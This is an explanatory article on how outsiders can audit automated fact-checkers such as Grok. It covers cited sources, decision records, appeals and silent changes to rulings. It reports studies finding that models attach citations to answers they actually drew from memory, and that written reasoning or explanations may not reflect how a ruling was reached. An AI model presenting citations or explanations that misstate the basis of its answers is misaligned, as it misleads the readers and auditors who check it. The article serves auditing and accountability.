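# Auditing automated fact-checkers: inspecting evidence, appealing rulings and detecting silent changes

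## Automated fact-checkers and what outsiders need to check them

An automated fact-checker is a computer system that judges whether a claim is true and shows its answer with little or no prior human review. Its ruling is whatever it publishes about the claim, which is usually a label such as "false", often a few sentences of explanation, and sometimes links to sources. The best-known example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies publicly on the social network X when someone tags it under a post and asks "is this true?". DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) notes that fact-checking was not Grok's main purpose, but users began using it that way.

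The company that runs an automated fact-checker can look up the instructions, search results and model version behind any answer, but almost everyone else has only the answer. An outside auditor is anyone who examines the system without that access, whether a user, journalist, researcher or regulator.

### From claim to ruling

In an invented example, a post reads, "The city closed 12 of its 40 libraries in 2025." On 3 March 2026 an automated fact-checker rules the claim false and cites a council report that lists nine closures. On 10 March it rules the same claim true, with no notice of the change.

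*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, describes the standard pipeline in the research literature. The first step is claim detection, in which software picks out sentences that assert something checkable and ranks them by how much they merit a check. It would discard "Our libraries are a disgrace" but keep the sentence about 12 of 40. The next step is claim matching, which compares the claim with those in published checks. If a local paper has already checked the statement that "a dozen branches shut last year", the system may be able to reuse the result, as long as both sentences make the same claim about the same year.

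If nothing matches, the system turns the claim into one or more searches and keeps the documents that look relevant, here the council report. A model then compares the claim with those documents and assigns a label from a fixed set. Finally, it may write an explanation, which can sound reasonable without following from the evidence. Kekatos and colleagues stress this danger because the readers are ordinary citizens.

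An error early in this chain can affect later steps. Suppose the council report stops at September and a later supplement lists three more closures. If the search misses the supplement, the model sees only nine closures and can choose the wrong label even if its reasoning is sound.

### The kinds in use

Chatbots that reply on a platform skip the first step, claim detection, because the user picks the claim. Perplexity, an AI search company, has run a similar bot on X.

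AI programs also write for Community Notes, X's programme in which contributors attach notes to posts and other contributors' ratings decide which notes appear. X opened it to AI writers in September 2025. By Indicator's count, the AI share of all notes rated helpful rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) explains that every note remains subject to human raters, so these AI writers are a borderline case of automated fact-checkers. The raters do filter notes, but mistakes can still spread. Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistaken note about MSNBC's footage of a "No Kings" protest that circulated as a screenshot before raters had finished assessing it.

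*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a three-month trial of the researchers' own AI writer on the live programme. The AI examined text, images and video, searched the web and X, and drafted notes. Raters found 13.07% of its notes helpful, a higher rate than 84.7% of individual human writers achieved, but lower than the 18.02% for all human notes combined. The comparison is rough because the AI notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which the scoring penalises.

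Another kind of system attaches an existing fact-check, written by a person, to new posts that repeat the claim, without judging the claim itself. *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (2023) drew on dozens of fact-checking outlets, in languages from Polish to Indonesian, to assemble material for building such tools. These systems typically fail by attaching a sound fact-check to a post that makes a different claim.

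Finally, research verifiers exist to measure what models can do. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already checked. Each model had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the professionals had chosen. The models needed curated evidence to be reliable, even when they could reason at length and search the web. A system on a social network has to find its own evidence, often within a minute, so a good laboratory score with curated evidence is weak support for trusting it.

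### How much people use them, and how often they are right

In their working paper *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that a September 2026 revision, retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and with two more authors, lowers the count to 1,555,275.

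The revision also changed the accuracy results. The earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% rate at which the professionals agreed with one another. Wack and Warren report the newer figures, which are based on 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With 188 posts, a gap of 1.4 points is too small to distinguish from no gap.

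This does not show that Grok is as good as a professional, because agreement is not the same as accuracy. Trained people differ on two posts in five, which makes them an imprecise standard, and a system can match their rate of agreement while making quite different mistakes. The average also can't show whether any single ruling, such as the one about the libraries, is right. The earlier version found that Grok models reached through the API, the interface other programs use to send a model questions, agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. An auditor who tests the API may therefore be testing a better system than the one the public uses.

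The bots do not reliably agree with each other either. The same version found that, on posts both had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6% of the time and contradicted each other 13.6% of the time, with one ruling "true" and the other "false". The remaining third were milder differences, and the measured rate of agreement depends heavily on how a comparison treats them. Wack and Warren gave Perplexity's model a sample of posts that Grok had already ruled on. Excluding posts it could not resolve, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" rulings and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

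Newer tests of chatbots are more encouraging but limited. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the monitoring company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions around false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and the AI summaries above search results did worse. But every narrative was false, so a system that denied everything would have scored full marks. Real questions are more mixed. Wack and Warren found that Grok ruled 51.4% of the posts X users asked about in early 2026 to be true, excluding posts it ruled neither true nor false.

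The British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fakes and false claims, and received misinformation both before and after it published its own checks of them. So a chatbot may not use a correct answer even when one is on the web. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is closer to the library case. Full Fact staff put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored, among other things, whether the answers stayed materially the same. The chatbots were accurate on many of the 22 questions analysed, but they presented outdated figures as current on others, and their answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases.

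The main audience for these answers is the person who asked. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from March to May 2025, the first months after Grok's integration into X. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose. General requests for information made up 36.6%, and requests to verify something made up 17.8%. The verification share is well above the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues found, though the two samples cover different months and languages. Most users (76.8%) asked Grok only once. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers.

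Rulings that few people see can still influence those who read them. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a chatbot's fact-check shifted beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Small audiences also make contradictory rulings harder to notice. If most people ask once and hardly anyone else looks, someone who reads that a claim is "false" on 3 March probably doesn't know the person who reads that it is "true" on 10 March, and neither has any reason to suspect a contradiction.

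Readers usually don't see a second opinion on the page either. Wack and Warren followed 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026, and only 3.3% ended up with a visible Community Note. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

### The professional routine

Human fact-checkers also make mistakes, but they follow a documented routine that helps show what the software leaves out. Kekatos and colleagues divide this routine into nine stages, based on interview studies and Lucas Graves's ethnography of American fact-checking organisations. Some newsrooms skip stages or follow them in a different order.

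| Stage | What a journalist might do in the library case | Counterpart in the automated pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Follow council meetings and local posts | Claim detection |
| Select | Decide that the closure figure deserves a check | Ranking of claims, or simply the user's question |
| Match | Look for earlier checks of the figure | Claim matching, with no stated test of when two claims are the same |
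| Construct | Settle what "closed", "libraries" and "in 2025" mean | Largely absent |
| Gather | Obtain the council report and ring the library service | Document retrieval |
| Adjudicate | Weigh the evidence and choose a verdict | Label |
| Justify | Publish the reasoning and the sources | Explanation, with no stated test of whether the evidence supports it |
| Correct | Amend the published check when a better count appears | Largely absent |
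| Intervene | Ask the speaker to withdraw the figure | Outside the pipeline |

The "construct" stage is needed because the same claim can be counted in different ways. A branch that shut for repairs in November may or may not count as closed, a mobile library may or may not count towards the 40, and "2025" could mean the calendar year or the council's financial year. Depending on these choices, nine and twelve could both be honest counts. A journalist has to choose an interpretation and can tell the reader which one she chose. Some research systems rewrite a claim so that it can stand alone, for example by replacing "the city" with the city's name, but Kekatos and colleagues point out that this does not specify the period, the population or the measure.

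Professional fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and they mostly choose false ones. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts in a large collection from 39 organisations were "true". A chatbot checks whatever users send it, so its record is hard to compare directly with theirs.

Professional fact-checkers also bind themselves to rules. The International Fact-Checking Network, the field's main standards body, certifies organisations that accept its Code of Principles. Four of the code's five commitments govern how the work is done: nonpartisanship and fairness, transparency of sources, transparency of methodology, and an open corrections policy. The fifth covers transparency about funding and organisation. The commitment on sources requires signatories to identify their sources "in enough detail that readers can replicate" the check. These commitments don't guarantee a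 correct verdict, but they give readers the means to find a wrong one and a place to complain about it.

### Inspecting, contesting and tracking

An automated fact-checker could give outsiders the same means of checking it. In the library case, these are three separate abilities, and a system can provide one without the others.

Inspecting a ruling means seeing what it is based on. On 3 March a reader can open the council report and count nine closures. Many rulings don't allow even that much. Grok named or linked a source in fewer than a third of the answers that Wack and Warren examined. But the report alone doesn't show how the system interpreted "closed", or whether it found a list of twelve and set it aside. Kekatos and colleagues call the missing information a "warrant", a statement separate from the verdict that somebody else can check. It would specify which document settled the question,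 what would change the ruling, and whether the same claim in other words would have received the same ruling.

Contesting a ruling takes more than evidence. Suppose the post's author has the library service's own list of twelve closures. If she sends the list to the chatbot, it may well correct itself in that conversation, but the ruling of 3 March will not change, and the next person to ask may get it again. She needs the system as a whole to have contestability, which means that people affected by a ruling have a way to challenge it and, if they are right, have it changed for everybody.

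Tracking means finding out that something changed. Someone who arrives on 10 March sees only "true" and can discover the reversal only if somebody kept the earlier ruling, with its date and the exact wording of the question. This is easier with public replies on X than with private chats, and outsiders have begun to use those replies. Indicator, for example, runs a dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests to Grok, with the median reply for each. But when Wack and Warren went back in August 2026 for posts that users had questioned in January and February, 11.5% were no longer available. Even two saved rulings would show only that the answer changed, since new evidence, a different model, altered criteria or chance could each have caused the reversal.

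Outsiders can have one of these abilities without the others. Perhaps the ruling of 10 March is correct, and the operator issued it after accepting a complaint from the post's author. In that case, contesting worked as it should. But the operator gave no notice of the change, so people who read "false" a week earlier still believe the post was wrong, and anyone who saved both rulings cannot tell whether the change was a correction or a malfunction.

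## Checking a ruling against its cited evidence

Someone who doubts the ruling of 3 March can start with the council report that the system linked to. That report is the ruling's cited evidence, meaning any source that a ruling names or links to as support. An auditor can ask four questions about cited evidence. Does the ruling name a source? Does the source exist and contain what the system attributes to it? Does it support the ruling? Did it determine the ruling, or did the system reach its answer some other way and attach the link afterwards? With a browser and some time, an outside auditor can usually answer all but the last question.

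### Does the ruling name a source?

Most of Grok's rulings on X give the reader nothing specific to look up. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of the replies that tagged Grok in January and February 2026 and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "factcheck this", which gave them 47,899 queries. They excluded queries about posts that had disappeared or were themselves replies, leaving 36,675, and recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of these. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each answer alongside the post and the question and sorted the answer into one of three groups.

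| What the answer offers | How it might read in the library case | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A link, or a specific outlet, document or institution | "The council's closure report lists nine." | 30.4% |
| A vague reference | "Reports indicate that only nine closed." | 59.8% |
| No source | "False. Nine closed." | 9.8% |

The top row is generous because it includes answers that name the council without a link, which leaves the reader to find the right document. The coding is also less certain than the decimal places imply. Two people checked Claude's work on 100 answers, but only its coding of Grok's verdicts (each agreed with it on 74), and Wack and Warren report no such check for sourcing. Some phrases, such as "government figures", could go in either of the first two groups. Sourcing was a footnote in their study, which mainly compares Grok with Community Notes. Still, a majority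 of answers could have had sources only if Claude wrongly coded about a fifth of all answers as unsourced.

Chatbots cite sources far more often in other settings. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Grok 4 gave at least one link in 88.1% of its answers, and the other five models ranged from 84.7% to 98.3%. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) put 11,200 queries to each of ten search-connected models from five companies, including xAI, and only 7.2% of the responses had no citation. So the reply bot on X probably omits sources because of how xAI set it up, and the company could likely add them without a better model.

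Models that link to sources more often are not necessarily more accurate. In the news study, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of the six models but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 gave links in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. Six models are too few to show whether citation rate and accuracy are related.

Even a full list of cited links omits what the system found but did not use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) counted 110,684 search results retrieved for Grok's answers, of which Grok cited 1.8%, compared with 13.3% for ChatGPT and 34.1% for DeepSeek. A low citation rate isn't a fault in itself, since most search results are useless.

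### Does the source exist and contain what the ruling attributes to it?

Early chatbots without a search tool often invented titles and links. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) observe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such inventions are fairly easy to spot. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving the model fetched documents before it answers.) With search-connected systems, the more common problem is a page that the auditor can't open.

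The share of cited links that fail to open varies widely between studies. *Verified Misguidance* could not retrieve 41.7% of the 396,670 distinct addresses that its ten models cited. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of search chatbots and of "deep research" agents that write long reports, got an error for roughly 15%. These rates are a poor measure of how often models invent sources, because a person with a browser could open some of the links that failed. The failures in *Verified Misguidance* were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, which block automated visitors, and those in *DeepTRACE* included paywalls as well as missing pages.

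An auditor should count unopened pages separately from pages that contradict the ruling. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI systems that carry out research, sorting each claim as supported, mismatched or unverifiable. In one task, their own system made 43 claims about earlier work, of which one was mismatched and four were unverifiable. Its failure rate is 2.3% if only the confirmed mismatch is counted and 11.6% if the unverifiable claims are included.

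Once the page is open, the auditor looks for the fact or quotation that the ruling takes from it. Software can do part of this, but a quotation can appear in the source and still be irrelevant to the claim. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure in which models proposed quotations for or against a claim, ordinary code confirmed that each quotation appeared in the source, and another model judged what it showed. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the models quoted a passage that named "a prank website called React 365" as the origin of some statement. The quotation was genuine, and the system ruled the claim refuted, although the passage concerned an unrelated news story and shared only the number 365 with the claim.

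The council report passes this test. The link works, and the report lists nine closures, just as the system stated.

### Does the source support the ruling?

The report stops at September, but the claim covers the whole year. Nine closures by the end of September could mean nine, twelve or fifteen by the end of December. Leaving aside reopened branches, the report would refute a claim that only eight libraries closed in 2025, but it cannot refute a claim of twelve. With that report alone, the system should have answered that it did not have enough evidence. The later supplement adds three closures, which brings the total to twelve and makes the claim true. Readers can easily miss this kind of error because the link works and the number on the page matches the number in the ruling.

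People and models also differ on how much a source must establish. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' test said that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage reported the crime and the sentence but not the names. A smaller model ruled the claim supported, matching the reference label, while a larger model from the same family ruled that there was not enough information. Both readings are defensible, so an auditor needs to state which standard she applies before she calls a citation bad.

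For answers with many sentences, researchers use two measures, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits to Liu and colleagues. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose the system had explained its library ruling in five statements with six citations:

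| Statement | Citation | Does the citation support it? | Is the statement fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city had 40 libraries in January 2025. | Library directory | Yes | Yes |
| Only nine of them closed during 2025. | Council report | No, it stops at September | No |
| Three of the nine were in the north of the city. | Council report | Yes | Yes |
| The council approved the closures in 2024. | Council minutes; local newspaper | Yes; yes | Yes |
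| No more closures followed in the autumn. | Page of opening hours | No | No |

Three of the five statements are fully supported, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations support their statements, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. If the system deleted the links to the council report and the opening hours from the unsupported statements, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60% because those statements would still lack support.

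Neither measure gives extra weight to the statement that decides the ruling. Here, that statement is in the second row, which fails. The system could add ten well-sourced sentences about the history of the library service and raise both scores without making the ruling any sounder. Wallat and colleagues give a real example of this problem. Asked how long a character in a novel was in a coma, a model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" (the book's title) and none to the answer, three months. It makes sense to first check the one or two statements that a fact-check's verdict depends on.

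Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of the material they checked was unsupported. Xu and colleagues (2026) judged about 11% of 98,020 claims insufficiently supported, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search were unsupported by their sources. *ReportBench* (2025) checked only cited statements and found that 78.87% of those by OpenAI's Deep Research agent and 72.94% of those by Google's matched the source. Venkit and colleagues report that citation accuracy, which corresponds to precision, ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

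The studies used different questions and units, so their error rates don't establish that chatbots have improved, even though the lowest rate is among the newest. Some of the systems tested are now old, and none of the studies measured short rulings on social media posts. The error rates are still a good reason to open the link before relying on a ruling.

Most of these studies also relied on software to decide whether a source supports a statement, and that software makes mistakes. Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 such decisions, so they used a language model. When human annotators did 100 of the same tasks, their labels correlated with the model's at 0.62, which the researchers call moderate. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), people agreed with the automated label 80% of the time.

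A checker that is wrong one time in five can distort the overall score as well as individual results. Suppose 80 of 100 citations support their statements, and the checker errs on 20% of both good and bad citations. It accepts 64 of the 80 good ones and 4 of the 20 bad ones, so it reports a precision of 68% for a system whose true precision is 80%. This calculation assumes that the human label is always right, which the bacon case makes doubtful. For a single disputed ruling, a person should read the source.

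### Did the source determine the ruling?

A citation can pass every check so far even if the cited document had no effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a passage that agreed. They call the second case post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same sentence and link in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if it points to a retrieved document that supports the statement and causally affected it.

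Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents that support it, so their citations cannot reflect how the answer was produced. Others write the answer and citations together, with the documents already available, which makes a faithful citation possible but doesn't guarantee one. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises work by Van Dort and Heuss (2026), who looked inside one such model and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

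Removing the relevant evidence can test whether a ruling depends on it. Pavlíček and colleagues did this with 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. In the normal condition, models acting as judges received the annotators' evidence for each claim, mixed with passages written for other claims. They had to rule the claim supported, refuted or conflicting, or answer that there was not enough information. In the other condition, they received only passages written for other claims, chosen for similar wording. The judges could not search, so the expected answer in this condition was always "not enough information".

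Without the evidence, the judges still reached a verdict on some of the 300 claims. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) decided 43, compared with 203 when the evidence was present. A model with 27 billion decided 21, compared with 146.

These verdicts were more accurate than random guesses. Of the smaller model's 43, 27 matched the reference label, as did 17 of the larger model's 21, while a coin toss between "supported" and "refuted" would match about 35% of the time on this sample. The models may have remembered the claims from training, and some of the leftover passages may have been relevant by accident, so Pavlíček and colleagues don't count every decision as an error. The smaller model gave the same verdict with and without the evidence on 33 claims, and the larger model did so on 17. These counts are more useful for judging what determined a ruling.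 If a system had cited the evidence for those rulings, the citation might well have supported them, but the model would have ruled the same way without seeing the evidence.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, edited the evidence instead. They took a fact that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, such as a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that reports the false date must have used the passages, while one that repeats the original must have relied on memory. In the library case, an auditor could change "nine" to "seven" in the council report and check which number the fact-checker gives.

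Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the facts came from memory. The rate depended on how far-fetched the false date was. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the remembered facts carried a citation. Software that checks for support did no better than chance at identifying remembered facts, although a careful reader would have noticed that the edited passages no longer contained them. With unedited documents, even a perfect support-checker could not identify remembered facts, because they agree with the document.

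A third test shows that a small edit to one source can change which source a model cites. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still available. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

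Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported a rate of up to 57% from a similar test. But they counted only answers in which the planted words came back, and Khan and Bhuyan found that those words appear in 60% to 74% of answers even without planting. The lower figures seem the better guide, although they come from a different and much smaller model. Even these figures show only that the model sometimes attaches citations by matching words, not where it got the answer.

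Pavlíček, Abbas, Khan and their colleagues tested only fairly small models that anyone can download, so the percentages may not carry over to Grok or ChatGPT. The library ruling is also unlikely to have come from memory, because models remember well-known facts much better than obscure ones, and few would have learnt about a city's branch closures from the previous year.

A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true may not need to know how the system reached its ruling. If the source is reliable and supports the ruling, that is reason enough to accept it. The system's process matters to people who want to predict or change what it will do next. If the library service publishes a corrected count, a system that relies on its sources should change its ruling once it finds the new page, while one that answers from memory may not. Outsiders can seldom tell which kind of system they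 are dealing with, because they can't edit the council report or withhold it from Grok to see whether the ruling changes. Tracing an error to the step that produced it also requires records that the operator holds.

### When the evidence changes or disappears

All these checks assume that the auditor sees the same page the system saw. But the council might replace its September report with a full-year edition at the same address. Anyone who followed the link from the 3 March ruling would then find twelve closures, and might conclude that the system had misread a clear document. Pages can also disappear. In an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), summarised in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, 27.1% of the cited addresses yielded no text because the page was inaccessible, had gone, or held something other than text. The links can also change when someone repeats the question,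 so an auditor can't use a later answer in place of the disputed one.

The remedy is to save a copy of the ruling and its evidence when the ruling is issued. A public web archive is better than a private folder because it records the date and has no stake in the dispute.

An auditor can use a hash to prove later that nobody has altered the copy. A hash is a fixed-length string that a program computes from the whole file, and it is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256 method. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing "nine" to "twelve" produces a completely different one. There is no known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the auditor publishes the hash on 3 March, she can hand over the file months later, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that this is the file she had on that date.

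Researchers already use hashes in this way. Pavlíček and colleagues recorded hashes of their code, instructions to the judge, set of claims and models, and their program won't run if any of them differs. Wack and Warren list the size and checksum of each Community Notes file they used, which serves the same purpose. But they publish only identifiers for the posts and Grok's replies, not the text, so anyone rechecking the sourcing figures has to fetch the text again and will miss whatever users have deleted since.

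A hash depends on the exact contents of a file, and many web pages include advertisements or a clock that change with every visit. Two copies of the same page can therefore have different hashes even though the council hasn't changed its report, so the auditor has to compare the text to find out whether anything important changed. She also can't tell from her copy what the system read. It may have used an older version stored by a search engine, or only the few lines that appeared in the search results. The operator could resolve this by saving a copy, with its hash, whenever the system retrieves a page.

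## Records of how a ruling was reached

A decision record is a stored account of the steps behind a single ruling. Saving every page the system retrieves would produce one part of that record. In the library case, an auditor can already see from the link that the council report stops at September. She needs the record to tell whether the system missed the supplement with the three later closures, found it and dropped it, or read it and misunderstood it, because each fault needs a different repair.

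### What a record has to hold

To replay the ruling of 3 March, meaning to go through it step by step and if possible run it again, an outsider would need these entries:

| Entry | What it might hold in the library case | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim as interpreted | "The council permanently closed 12 of its 40 branches between 1 January and 31 December 2025." | Whether the system checked the claim that the post made |
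| Search queries | "council library closures 2025 report" | Whether the search was likely to find the supplement |
| Documents retrieved | Saved copies of the report, the supplement and seven news stories, in order | Whether the evidence was available |
| Documents discarded | The supplement, ranked ninth when the model could read eight documents | Whether the system dropped something important |
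| Model version | The exact model and its release date | Whether the same model ruled on 10 March |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's question | Whether the instructions favoured council documents |
| Settings | The degree of randomness and the limits on length | How to run the request again |
| Raw output | "False", with everything else the model wrote | What the model decided |
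| Later filter | A rule that blocks "true" without an official source | Whether other software changed the model's answer |

The discarded documents are easy to forget because a ruling doesn't cite them. The order of the documents may matter too. In a second study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared two runs on 100 claims. The model read the same passages in both runs for 99 of the claims, but in a different order for 31. Accuracy was 65% in one run and 61% in the other. Order may not explain the whole gap, since identical requests also sometimes received different verdicts.

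Rerunning a fact-check may produce a different answer even with a complete record, and by then the provider may have withdrawn the model. The stored output of each step is therefore more useful than the instructions for repeating it, provided that the operator hasn't edited it since. Tamper-evident storage can help reveal such edits.

### Why an explanation is not a record

Many rulings come with a written explanation, which is different from the decision record that software saves while the system runs. A model writes the explanation, which can be fluent without describing how the model reached its answer.

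Even when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought, nothing guarantees that the answer follows from the reasoning. The model produces both by predicting the next word, as Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*.

One of Pavlíček and colleagues' test claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found a sentence that said the holiday honours those contributions. It wrote that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A checking program found that no passage backed this verdict and replaced it with "not enough information", which was also wrong. Someone who saw only the final ruling would probably have blamed the search,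 even though the system had found the right evidence and the model had described it correctly.

An auditor should save the model's written reasoning along with its other outputs, but should not treat it as reliable evidence of why the model ruled as it did.

### What working fact-checkers asked for

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals in June and July 2024 about what they needed from automated tools. Three worked in Poland, and the others in countries including Argentina, India, Nigeria, Ukraine and Zimbabwe.

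The interviewees wanted to know which terms a system searched for, which sources it checked, why it treated a source as relevant and credible, and which passage led to the verdict. They mostly wanted this so that others could repeat the check. One described directing readers to the exact page of a database, and some avoided paid tools because their readers couldn't use them.

They also wanted reasons for uncertainty. Several didn't know how to interpret a confidence score, and one said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. He would have welcomed a specific reason, for example that a key report's author had often had papers retracted. Likewise, "the council report stops at September" would be much more useful than "70% confident".

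Few wanted a full technical log. An American journalist recalled a tool whose makers had linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she thought no journalist would understand. She preferred a plain account of, for example, which posts the tool had searched and which keywords it had used to narrow them down. An operator could meet both needs with a short account that links to the full record.

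Only three of the ten raised faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects what the model actually did). But the other requests depend on faithfulness. For example, a list of search terms is useless if the system never used them.

Ten volunteers can't represent the whole profession, and their needs differ from the public's. They check a tool's output before publishing anything. The woman who wrote the library post would read the record after publication, and might care most about how the system had interpreted her words.

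### Finding the step that failed

Pavlíček and colleagues show what an auditor could do with complete records. Their fact-checker retrieves up to 40 passages and selects at most eight. A model called the judge marks which of these support or refute the claim and gives a verdict. Ordinary code then checks the verdict against validation rules. One rule requires that the judge marked at least one passage as agreeing with the verdict. If the verdict fails a rule, the code replaces it with "not enough information".

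The researchers tested this system on 293 claims, 193 from two collections based on Wikipedia and 100 from AVeriTeC, which pairs real-world claims with evidence from the web. For 228 of these claims, human annotators had recorded the evidence that settled the claim, so the researchers could look for it at every step. If it wasn't among the 40 candidates, it had been missed in retrieval, and if it was among them but not in the selected passages, it had been lost in selection. If the judge had all of the evidence and the final ruling was still wrong, the researchers compared the verdicts before and after validation to see which of the two steps had caused the error.

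They ran the test under two conditions. In the first, the system searched small stores that held little except the annotated evidence, which made retrieval easy. In the second, it searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, large collections of archived web pages. The wrong rulings on the 228 claims broke down as follows:

| Where the gap appeared | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
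| The store lacked the evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Selection dropped it | 2 | 3 |
| The software failed to complete the task | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had the evidence, but the ruling was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small stores, a better search could have corrected almost none of the errors. With the full stores, it might have helped with 28 errors, while another 37 involved evidence that was missing from the stores. These categories show where the expected evidence went missing, but they don't prove what caused each error, because other evidence might have been enough. The last row is also less certain for the full stores because, for AVeriTeC, the researchers could check only whether some part of each cited page had reached the judge, and it may have been the wrong part.

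The records were especially useful for explaining abstentions. In the small-store test, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The judge had all the annotated evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those and reached verdicts on the other 18, but a validation rule overturned those verdicts, so readers would have seen the same answer for all 33.

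The most harmful rule was meant for claims about what somebody had said. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which matched the annotators' label. The program chose which claims to review by looking for reporting words, and it mistook "states" for a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states". On AVeriTeC, validation as a whole cut the number of correct rulings from 71 to 65, but from the final rulings alone, the judge seemed too cautious.

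Pavlíček and colleagues don't conclude that operators should remove such rules, because a verdict that nobody can connect to a passage is of little use to a reader. The balance between the two causes also depends on the model. When ten models judged identical evidence, the judges accounted for 391 of 476 abstentions of this kind and the rules for 85. The main results come from one small model, and the team had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, though the method is easier to transfer.

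An auditor of the library ruling has no annotators, but she has the supplement and can trace it through the record. If the system's index lacks it, the operator has to add it. If the search missed it, the query may need rewording. If it ranked ninth and the judge could read only eight documents, the ranking or the limit is at fault. If the judge read it and still answered "false", the judging step is at fault. If the judge answered "true", the auditor should check the filter.

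### A commercial system that keeps records

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a product that stores the evidence behind every ruling. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it, and the figures are their own. The system asks several models, called readers, from different providers about each part of a claim, then saves their answers and combines them with a fixed formula. Readers A and B check every claim. Reader C, which is slower and more expensive, also checks the claim unless A and B both confidently find it supported.

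The company tested the system on the 29,320 claims in LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark that tests whether a given document supports a statement. The system scored 79.51% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements it accepted and the share of unsupported statements it rejected. The best published competitor scored 79.45%, so the two are effectively level, given a 95% interval of 78.47% to 80.53%. The company switched off the search because the benchmark supplies the document for each claim, so the test didn't cover retrieval errors.

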